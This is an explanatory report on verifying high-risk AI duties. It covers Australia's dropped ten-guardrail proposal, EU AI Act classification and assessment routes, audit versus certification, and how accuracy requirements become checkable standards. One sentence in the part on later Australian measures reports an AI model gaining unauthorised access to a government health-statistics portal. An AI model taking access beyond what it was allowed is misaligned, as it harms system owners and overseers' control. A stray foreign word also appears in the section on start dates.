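# Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI: conformity assessment, audit and public certification

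## What the guardrails are, and what it means to verify them

A mandatory guardrail for AI is a legal duty on the organisations that build or use an AI system, intended to prevent harm. Examples include testing a system before release and making sure that a person can overrule it. (Engineers also use "guardrail" to mean a filter that stops a model from producing certain outputs.) These duties usually apply only to AI that the relevant law defines as high-risk, meaning that its use can seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or access to important services. Software that ranks job applicants is a standard example, while software that plans parcel deliveries is normally not covered.

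Once an organisation has a duty, outsiders still need a way to know whether it has complied. A company can easily claim that it has tested its product for bias. Conformity assessment, audit and certification are procedures that might give such a claim some weight. People in AI policy often use these terms as if they were interchangeable, or as if a government had to pick one. The European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal regime of this kind. Australia proposed one in 2024 and dropped it fifteen months later. The Australian text is still the easier place to start, because it is short and left open who would do the checking.

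### Who owes the duties

The Australian government made the proposal in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a consultation paper that its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in September 2024. Eight months earlier, the government had reported a broad consensus that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm, and the paper described what compulsory ones might look like.

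The duties fall on developers and deployers. A developer builds an AI system, or has it built, and supplies it; the EU AI Act calls this organisation a "provider". A deployer uses the system in its own work or services. With a tool that screens CVs, the software firm is the developer and the employer that runs applications through it is the deployer. The Australian draft separated the two less clearly. It defined a deployer as anyone who "supplies or uses" a system to provide a product or service, so a firm selling a finished tool would fit both definitions. The department asked for comments on how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer, and pointed to the EU rule that whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts their own name on it, takes on the developer's role.

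The line between developer and deployer matters because the department wanted each duty to go to whoever could act on the risk. An employer that uses a screening tool over the internet cannot see the training data or change the model, so it cannot fix a bias in either. It does know things the developer may not, such as which vacancies it uses the tool for and whether its recruiters ever overrule the score. When a developer releases a model openly, the deployer can alter it, so more of the responsibility can reasonably shift to the deployer.

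The Department of Industry, Science and Resources leaned towards using principles to decide which systems count as high-risk. Systems would be judged by the harm they could do, including to a person's rights, health, safety or legal position, and by how severe and widespread that harm would be. The department also asked whether a fixed list of uses, as in the EU, would work better. In its own examples, a service that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and can discriminate against whole groups, but a system that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data probably would not be. The department also proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model (one that people can use for many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot), reasoning that nobody can foresee all its uses.

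### The ten guardrails

Organisations developing or deploying high-risk AI would have had to do ten things, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out in this order:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, covering who is responsible for what, how staff get their training and how the organisation intends to comply.
2. Run a risk management process that identifies risks, reduces them and keeps looking for new ones.
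3. Protect the system and govern its data: where the data came from, whether the organisation obtained it legally, whether it is fit for the purpose and what biases it contains.
4. Test the system against measurable criteria before release, and monitor it afterwards.
5. Enable human oversight, so that a qualified person can understand the outputs, intervene and reverse a decision where necessary.
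6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and use best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people whom the system affects badly a way to complain and to contest the outcome.
8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers tell deployers about data, limitations and risks, and deployers report serious failures back.
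9. Keep records that allow third parties to assess compliance.
10. Carry out conformity assessments "to demonstrate and certify compliance with the guardrails".

The first eight guardrails are about conduct, although several also produce documents. The last two allow others to check the rest. Under guardrail 9, the records would include a general description of the system, its design specifications with the testing method and results, a description of the datasets and their origin, an assessment of the oversight measures, the system's capabilities and limitations, and the risk management steps. The organisation would have to hand over these records, often called a technical file, when authorities request them and for a conformity assessment. The department worried about the burden on small firms and suggested a lighter version for them.

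Compliance with much of the wording is hard to check. Data must be "fit for purpose" and oversight "meaningful", and two honest people could disagree about whether the same hiring tool meets either requirement. The department expected technical standards to supply the missing detail, and noted that a law can make following a standard one way to show compliance.

### What guardrail 10 would have required

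An organisation would have needed a conformity assessment before placing a high-risk system on the market, and periodically afterwards at an interval that guardrail 10 does not specify. It would also have needed a new assessment if a deployer retrained the system, or if the system changed in a way that significantly affected compliance. Read literally, this requirement would cover any retraining by a deployer, however slight its effect. Systems of this kind change often, so a single assessment at release would soon be out of date.

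The assessment would rest on the records under guardrail 9 and the accountability process under guardrail 1, so it would primarily be an examination of documents. Neither guardrail 9 nor guardrail 10 mentions a right for the assessor to run the system. An assessor can ask whether a bias test described in the file used a sound method, but an assessor who cannot repeat the test must rely largely on the honesty of whoever wrote the file.

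After the assessment, the organisation would "attain certification of compliance", which it could communicate to the public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed developers themselves, third parties, and government entities or regulators as possible assessors, but did not choose among them. It said the choice might depend on whether there were enough competent assessors, and that the arrangement for the first years might differ from the long-term one. It is reasonable for a consultation paper to leave this open, but guardrail 10 therefore covered arrangements as different as a developer assessing its own product and a regulator examining it.

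### Conformity assessment, audit, certification, accreditation

The vocabulary for verifying guardrails was settled long ago in other industries. It comes from ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard last revised in 2020, and from related standards for laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and the bodies that supervise them. Conformity assessment is any demonstration that a product, service, process, person or management system meets stated requirements. The definition doesn't specify who must do the demonstrating, so it includes a developer checking its own product.

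Under the standard, the assessor first selects what to examine: which version of the product, which requirements and which samples. The assessor then establishes the facts by testing, inspection or audit. Someone reviews the findings and decides whether they show that the product meets the requirements. (Under the related rules for product certifiers, this person must have taken no part in the testing.) If the decision is favourable, the assessor issues a statement that the product meets the requirements. To keep the statement valid, the assessor has to repeat some of the work later.

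An audit is part of the fact-finding in a conformity assessment. The auditor gathers relevant information and judges objectively how far the requirements are met. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both developer and deployer does this and issues a report or an opinion. A certificate comes at the end, as one form the final statement can take. A country choosing how to verify its guardrails should therefore treat audits and certificates as possible parts of conformity assessment rather than alternatives to it. An assessment can do without an audit if tests alone are enough to show whether the requirements are met, and it can end without a certificate because the product failed or nobody asked for one.

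What does vary is the relation between the checker and the thing under check, and here the standard distinguishes three positions:

- In a first-party check, the organisation that supplies the product examines it. The EU AI Act calls its version of this "internal control"; the plainer name is self-assessment. The resulting statement is a declaration.
- In a second-party check, somebody with a user's interest in the product examines it, as when an employer tries out a screening tool before buying it.
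- In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user either.

Under these definitions, only a third party can certify. A certificate is its formal statement that the requirements are met, and a proper one gives its scope and how long it is valid. The third party may take its fee from the firm it examines, as most certifiers do, so "independent" means less here than the ordinary word might suggest. A regulator that assesses a private firm's hiring tool also counts as a third party. A government department that assesses a tool it plans to use on its own applicants is closer to a second party, even though it is a public body.

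Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined task. It applies to the assessor and does not certify any AI system. A laboratory accredited to test electrical equipment, for example, might know nothing about bias in recruitment. The EU also has notified bodies, which are assessors that a member state has authorised to carry out third-party conformity assessments under a named law.

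The Australian draft let developers assess their own systems, and it promised "certification" whoever did the assessment. In the standard vocabulary, however, a developer that assesses itself can only issue a declaration. The distinction matters because the organisation was going to advertise the result. A job applicant who read that a screening tool had certification of compliance could not have told from those words whether anyone except the seller had examined it.

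### One hiring tool, three documents

In this invented example, a software firm sells a tool, now in version 4, that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview. A supermarket chain uses it to fill jobs in its shops. There are three documents about the tool.

The first is the developer's declaration, a two-page document that identifies version 4, lists the guardrails and carries a director's signed statement that the tool meets them. An outsider can conclude from it that a named company has committed itself to a specific claim about a specific product. That has some value, because a regulator or customer can hold the company to the claim if it turns out to be false, and that prospect may have made the director read the technical file before signing. The declaration doesn't show that anyone else has checked the claim, or that the tests behind it were any good.

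An auditor's report is longer and less comfortable to read. The auditor, whom neither company controls, ran 20,000 of the chain's past applications through version 4 and found that the tool recommended 32% of the men and 24% of the women, so women were recommended at three-quarters of the men's rate. The auditor also found from the chain's records that recruiters had opened fewer than 2% of the applications the tool rejected. Outsiders who read the report can see what the auditor examined, how, and what it found, and can dispute any of it. For example, they might argue that the men in the sample had more experience of shop work. The findings apply to those applications and that version, and provide little evidence of how the tool would treat candidates for nursing jobs.

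Guardrail 4 requires measurable criteria, but the exact methods and metrics depend on the use. Unless another source sets a minimum rate, the auditor can report that the rate is three-quarters but cannot call the shortfall a breach.

The one-page certificate names the body that issued it, the product and version, the use (recruitment for retail jobs), the standard applied and an expiry date. It contains no test results. An outsider may conclude that a body with no stake in selling or using the tool examined it against that standard and decided that it passed. How much assurance this gives depends on how demanding the standard is and how capable the body is, and accreditation bears only on the body's capability. If the standard requires the developer to measure the gap between men and women but sets no limit on it, the tool can hold a valid certificate even when the auditor's unfavourable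 report is correct.

What a certificate certifies deserves more attention than it usually gets. ISO/IEC 42001, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented as a baseline for trustworthy AI, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, covering who is responsible, how the organisation assesses impacts and what documentation it passes on. A certificate against this standard shows that the software firm has these arrangements, not that version 4 treats applicants fairly, although the firm's advertising may leave that impression.

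The developer may commission the audit and rely on it when signing the declaration, and a certifier may accept the same report as part of its evidence. If the supermarket chain later retrains the tool on its own recent hires, the audit report still accurately describes what the auditor tested in the spring, but the certificate no longer covers the tool in use, because it is not the version 4 on the page. Under guardrail 10, the retraining would also have required a new assessment.

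### What became of the proposal

*From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Kosterit, 2026) reports that the consultation drew more than 300 responses, and that industry warned the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation. The voluntary standard that the government had issued alongside the proposals was dropped first. On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI, published new guidance built around six practices. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, by the law firm MinterEllison, notes that this guidance effectively replaced the standard.

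The government set aside the mandatory guardrails on 2 December 2025, when it released its National AI Plan. The plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the ten guardrails. In it, the government maintains that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, leaves each regulator in charge of its own field and creates an AI Safety Institute to test, monitor and advise. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a major reversal. Kosterit quotes the government as saying it would not proceed with the guardrails "at this time".

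Australia has since announced other AI measures, but none revives the ten guardrails. The Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* sets out the government's July 2026 promise of national standards for large data centres and AI training, with legislation to follow early in 2027. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, from the same month, includes a digital duty of care, privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions within federal agencies, but no general duty to assess high-risk systems.

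The largest step came on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. The prime minister announced a new regulator and a set of mandatory duties for frontier AI developers, the companies that make the most advanced models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists third-party evaluation of models among these duties, along with security controls, published safety frameworks and rapid incident reporting. Compulsory outside checking has thus returned to Australian policy, but on that definition it would cover only the companies that train powerful models, not an ordinary software firm that builds a CV screener on top of one or the supermarket that uses the screener. The government has not given a date for the legislation or the size of the penalties, and has promised more consultation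 first (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). Later that month a parliamentary committee also recommended an AI safety regulator, among more than 40 proposals, none of which is law yet (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

The supermarket's nearest new obligation is modest. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect an individual (Neely 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). The rule still applies if a human reviews the output. Screening job applicants seems to qualify. The chain would then have to disclose that it uses such a program, but the rule does not require anyone to check whether the program works.

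The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment begin on 2 December 2027, under the amendment of July 2026. Its duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers begin on 2 August 2028.

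## Which systems must be assessed, and by which route

A system undergoes a conformity assessment only if someone has first classified it as high-risk. Under both the EU AI Act and the Australian proposal, the developer normally classifies its own system. A developer that wrongly classifies a system as not high-risk, whether by mistake or deliberately, skips the risk management and the technical file as well as the assessment, and a regulator may not notice for years. The classification rules therefore matter about as much as the requirements that follow.

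### Principles or a list

The Australian draft gave organisations six principles to weigh. They cover harm to individuals, to groups of people (including the collective rights of cultural groups), and to the country's economy, society, environment and rule of law, as well as the severity of the harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set no score or threshold, so two firms selling similar rostering software could disagree in good faith about whether it is high-risk. The department itself said only that such software could be high-risk, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties.

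The principle on severity is also circular, because an organisation judging how bad the harm might be could consider how well its existing safeguards work. A developer confident in its own bias testing might conclude that its system was not high-risk, and would then never have to show the testing to anyone.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists particular high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as benefits, credit, and life and health insurance), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Separate rules cover AI in products that already need safety approval.

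The EU scheme also uses principles. Before adding a use to Annex III, the European Commission must consider how widely people use such systems, whether those affected can opt out, how unequal the power is between them and the deployer, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. These are close to the Australian questions, but the Commission answers them once for a whole class of systems, while each Australian organisation would have answered them for itself.

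A list can become outdated. The Commission may add uses only within the eight areas, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. A ninth area would need new legislation. Canada's draft AI law, which never passed, listed systems that moderate or rank online content. Annex III does not, although the EU regulates large platforms under a different law. Even so, a list seems safer where developers classify their own systems, because a regulator can prove much more easily that a developer ignored an entry than that it weighed six principles badly.

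### The EU test, step by step

The current wording of the test appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. Leaving aside the practices that the Act bans outright, a developer has to work through roughly these questions:

1. Is it an AI system at all? The definition covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. A spreadsheet that only applies rules a person wrote falls outside it.
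2. Is the system a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and does that law require a third-party assessment of the product? If both answers are yes, the system is high-risk under Article 6(1).
3. Does its intended purpose match a use in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless an exemption applies.
4. Does it meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3)?
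5. Does it profile people? If it does, a system with a listed use is always high-risk and the developer cannot claim the exemption.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which means the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical file. What the system could do matters only indirectly. This gives developers a reason to describe their products vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to discourage this. Under the draft, a developer whose advertising promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

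### AI inside regulated products

For products covered by Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the second question has two parts, and many cases depend on the meaning of "safety component". EU legislators came to think that the original definition was unclear and might cover too much. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment of July 2026, says that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, efficiency, user assistance or quality control does not qualify. A product's need for outside assessment also does not count if the only reason for it is something with no bearing on health or safety, such as radio interference.

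The change is limited because a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever its purpose. For example, software that assigns lift cars to floors may be meant only to shorten queues, but it is a safety component if a fault could set a car moving with its doors open. A developer therefore has to examine how its system might fail before it can say that the rules do not apply.

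Some product laws define "safety component" themselves, but according to legal commentary on Mondaq, only the AI Act's definition counts for this test under the Commission's draft guidelines. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the amendment changed that definition, so its examples may need to be reviewed.

The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and some other products, so the laws for each sector have to incorporate them. The July amendment moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to identify where other product laws already give equal protection, and may then limit the AI Act's duties there. Manufacturers of medical devices or lifts therefore do not yet know exactly which duties they will face.

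### The exemption that developers grant themselves

A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 6(3), that is the case if the system does any one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a uniform layout;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a letter;
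- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

The bar on profiling limits the exemption considerably. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that scores applicants does this, so its developer cannot claim the exemption by calling the score "preparatory".

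The developer applies the exemption without prior approval. It has to document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. An authority can overrule the classification and fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The July amendment shortened the registration form, so the developer no longer has to enter a short summary of why it considers the system not high-risk, or list the member states where the system is on the market. The public will see which of the four conditions the developer relies on, but not the argument for it. The European Union said the change would reduce costs while keeping the systems visible. The saving looks small, because the developer must still write the full reasoning, and a journalist or a rival firm could have used the summary.

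Even the longer form would have missed some cases. The duty to register applies to developers who accept that their system has a listed use but claim the exemption. Developers who decide that their system falls outside Annex III altogether have nothing to register, and wrongly deciding this is a more comfortable mistake than wrongly claiming the exemption.

### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43 of the Act, developers assess their own systems for every listed use except biometrics, and no outside body takes part before release. This covers hiring tools, credit scoring, exam marking, asylum assessments and software used by judges. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment of AI systems outside product safety, at least at first, because certifiers had most of their experience in that field. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies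 for these uses. The supply of assessors therefore shaped the EU's choice, as the Australian department had expected it might in Australia.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have a special rule. A developer may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, or "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the notified body's role goes to the market surveillance authority, the public regulator for systems already on the market. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing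 the rest. That standard does not cover the requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight, so if the duties applied today, a face-recognition developer would have to use a notified body.

Biometric systems face stricter assessment when standards are missing, on the sensible view that a developer should not assess its own system without an agreed standard. It is a little odd, then, that the developer of a CV screener assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists.

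Products follow the procedure in their own safety law, even if their AI has a listed use, and the assessment must include the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess itself if it follows harmonised standards, and the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds a high-risk AI component. The July amendment rules out the reading, found in some earlier papers, that any product containing high-risk AI must go to a notified body because Article 6(1) applies only where product law requires a third-party assessment. To assess itself, the manufacturer must also have followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until those exist, it cannot use the option in practice.

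### Three cases

The CV screener from the supermarket example is meant to filter and evaluate job applicants, a use listed in Annex III. Because it profiles people, it does not qualify for the exemption. The software firm that sells it must assess it, and no outside body will review it before release unless the firm invites one. This is a light check for a product that can shut thousands of people out of work, and most of the protection will have to come from the quality of the self-assessment and from regulators after release.

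Whether face recognition is high-risk depends on how it is used. Annex III leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be, so unlocking a phone with a face is not high-risk. It does list identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, which is what a shop does when it compares every customer's face with a list of suspected thieves. The supplier of the shop's system must have it assessed by a notified body, unless the standards are ready in time and the supplier follows them. The shop also needs a lawful ground under data protection law, because classifying a use as high-risk does not authorise it. The AI Act also restricts live face recognition by police in public places.

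The third case is a component in a hospital scanner that marks suspected tumours for a radiologist. If it fails, a patient may go untreated, so it is a safety component. EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess devices that inform diagnosis, and manufacturers cannot avoid this by following standards. The component is therefore high-risk, and the notified body checks whether it meets the AI requirements as part of assessing the device. A convenience feature in the same scanner, such as one that rearranges the menus to suit each operator, is not high-risk if its failure could not hurt anyone.

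### How the duties divide

Most of the duties before release fall on the developer, which must meet the technical requirements, compile the technical file, run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment and register the system if it is listed. When using the system, the deployer must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure the input data it controls is relevant, watch for problems and report them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform its workers before using a high-risk system on them, and a deployer must tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them.

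The Australian draft divided the work similarly. Developers would have carried out the assessment before release, and only deployers would have had to set up a complaints process.

The EU conformity assessment covers only the use the developer intends for a system. If a supermarket uses AI to screen job applications and its recruiters almost never open the ones it rejects, no assessment before release will reveal that. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use most listed high-risk systems. Firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same, but a supermarket screening job applicants does not have to.

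Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the supermarket retrains its screener on its own recent hires in a way the original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance, the supermarket becomes the developer of the retrained version and must put it through a conformity assessment.

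A supermarket is poorly placed to do that alone. The July amendment therefore requires the original developer to give its successor enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted technical access, including for testing. A developer that withholds these can now be fined. But the duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier of general office software will surely put that condition in its contract. A customer who ignores it then has all the duties of a developer but no right to the information needed to meet them. The rule is fair to the supplier, but it gives no extra protection to the applicants whom the customer screens.

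### Where general-purpose models fit

The Australian proposal treats every general-purpose model as high-risk. The EU Act instead sets separate duties for these models, such as the one behind a chatbot, and applies its high-risk rules to the systems that companies build from them.

The European Commission's draft guidelines take a strict line on general-purpose systems such as chatbots. If the developer presents a system as useful for more or less anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A company that markets a chatbot as an assistant for every office task could therefore become the developer of a high-risk hiring tool. It can avoid this by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials. An employer that still uses the chatbot to rank applicants may then have changed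 its purpose and become the developer. It is unclear whether pasting a few CVs into a chat window is enough to count as such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

More often, a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model. As the tool's developer, the firm must show that the tool complies, although it may know little about how the model was trained. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the model's supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the model openly. A written agreement with everyone who downloads an open model seems impractical.

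The choice of model can also change which regulator supervises a system. A national authority normally supervises the hiring tool, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, does so if the company selling the tool also made the model. The Commission is responsible for most required outside assessments of systems under the AI Office, and has notified bodies carry them out. AI in Annex I products remains under the authorities for those products.

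### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively because standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an old design without an assessment. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

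A CV screener that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore serve private employers indefinitely without an assessment. The术语 "the same type and model" is workable for a lift or a scanner but harder to apply to a cloud service that its developer updates every fortnight, and the amendment does not define when a series of small updates becomes a significant change. The exemption also gives developers an incentive to release early and then leave the design unchanged, even if the tool turns out to be biased.

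### Other countries

Three other legislatures have divided the checking differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026. Colorado passed its act on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 after legislators failed to agree on a rewrite. The table shows these three laws as first passed, so it is not a guide to the law in force in late 2026, especially in Colorado. The last row adds the Australian proposal for comparison.

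| Law or proposal | Who checks | When | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The company decides whether its AI is "high-impact" and can ask the science ministry to confirm; certification is encouraged but optional | Before supplying the system | No public register of assessments |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or an outside body; outside certification is compulsory for systems on a government list | Before use, and after significant changes | The developer reports its classification to a government portal |
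| Colorado, 2024 act | The deployer, or a contractor it hires | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | A statement on the deployer's website; the attorney general can request the assessment |
| Australia, 2024 proposal | The developer, a third party or the government; never decided | Before release, periodically, and after retraining or significant changes | A "certification" that the organisation could advertise |

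Colorado's act is unusual because it makes the deployer responsible for the recurring assessment. An employer would have had to review each year how its hiring tool worked on its own applicants, which the EU's assessment before release cannot show. But the employer could have done the review itself, and the public would have seen only a general statement.

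## Turning general duties into requirements that can be checked

Developers, notified bodies and regulators all need a specific requirement to assess a high-risk system against, and the law is often too general to provide one. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". An assessor can test whether a tool gives the right answer 92% of the time, but can't determine from the test whether 92% is appropriate.

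The Australian draft calls for "meaningful" human oversight, which is also hard to check. If recruiters overrule a hiring tool in 1% of cases, the tool may be nearly always right, or the recruiters may have stopped paying attention. Assessors could tell which if they had agreed on a test beforehand. For example, the employer might add 50 wrongly rejected applications to the pile and require recruiters to catch at least 40, though someone would still have to choose that threshold.

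EU legislators left the wording general on purpose. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements", meaning the results a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to European standards. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) accept in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that this approach has worked in many traditional product sectors. They think it is harder with AI, because a model's performance is statistical and how good it needs to be depends on where people use it.

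### From "appropriate accuracy" to a pass rule

The main example is software that examines photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One such app claimed "99.8% accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy means the share of all predictions that are correct. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well on the general population.

In its request to the standards bodies for the AI Act, the Commission defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform its intended task, and warned against confusing this with the narrower statistical measure. The developer therefore has to choose a metric that suits the task and justify the choice in the technical file.

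Suppose 100,000 people photograph a mole and 200 of them have melanoma. The invented figures below compare two tools with a program that never flags anyone. Recall is the share of melanomas that a tool finds, and precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma.

| | Melanomas found | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none flagged |
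| Tool A | 150 | 2,000 | 98.0% | 75% | 7.0% |
| Tool B | 190 | 8,000 | 92.0% | 95% | 2.3% |

The useless program ranks first on accuracy, and the tool that finds the most cancers ranks last. The order is reversed for recall, but a program that flagged everybody would have perfect recall, so the developer has to balance missed cancers against false alarms.

Tool B finds 40 more melanomas than tool A and sends 6,000 more healthy people for an examination. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss one way to choose between such tools, which is to count a missed melanoma as U times as bad as a false alarm. Tool A then has a penalty of 50U + 2,000 and tool B a penalty of 10U + 8,000, so B has the lower penalty whenever U is above 150. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but whether one missed melanoma is worse than 150 needless examinations is a value judgement, and some people would reject any exchange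 rate between a patient's death and a health service's workload.

Developers can bury the same judgement in a combined score without noticing. The F-score merges precision and recall into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives recall more weight. With β at 2, a common setting, tool A scores much higher than tool B, and tool B scores higher only when β passes about 10. An assessor who finds "β = 10" in a technical file cannot easily work out how many false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately and explaining any weights. The Act requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people but does not explicitly require separate metrics.

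The developer also has to decide whose moles to test the tool on. If only 10 of the 200 melanomas are on dark skin, tool B could miss half of those and still have 95% recall. Developers usually try to prevent this by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the test data as in the full dataset. Stratifying by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together requires a very large dataset, so developers usually compromise by matching each proportion separately but not the combinations. The test may then reveal little about Black women even if it includes enough women and enough Black patients.

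The developer then needs a threshold, and there are reasonable arguments for different ones. It could require recall of at least 92%, because dermatologists achieve about that (another invented figure), or accept lower recall, because many users would otherwise see no doctor at all.

A threshold also needs a rule for deciding whether a tool has met it. Tool B's measured recall of 95% is above the 92% threshold, but with only 200 melanomas in the test, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 91%. The tool passes if the rule uses the measured figure, but fails if the developer must allow for the margin of error. The rule must also specify whether every group has to reach the threshold or only the average.

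A requirement that an assessor can check might then set limits on the tool's performance on images that the developer kept out of training and that come from clinics like those that will use it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall would have to be at least 90% overall and at least 85% for each skin-tone group, and the tool could flag at most 10% of healthy people.

Specialists can settle whether the developer kept the test images separate, calculated the interval correctly and sampled the right clinics, but they have no special authority on how many missed cancers are tolerable, which groups should have their own figure, or whether uncertainty should be resolved in favour of the seller or the patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the choices "techno-normative" because in practice they involve both kinds of question at once. A data scientist who picks a metric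 also decides which errors matter.

### How a standard acquires legal force

The EU supplies the missing detail mainly through harmonised standards. The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent one for AI in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the final Act. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

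A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission, seven of its officials were registered with the committee as observers, who can advise on the law but cannot vote and do not draft. A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, in which the national bodies and other interested parties can comment. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote on it.

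The work fell badly behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures the two organisations agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, a standard could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The organisations aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

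A published standard gains special legal status only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must first assess the text and find that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Parliament or a member state can object after the citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, developers who follow it benefit from a presumption of conformity. The Commission's public guidance explains that this presumption moves the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the product does not conform. In correspondence with the European Ombudsman, the Commission described such manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong. The presumption is still valuable to developers, because a regulator who thinks 90% recall is too low has a much harder case against a company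 that followed a cited standard than against one that chose its own method.

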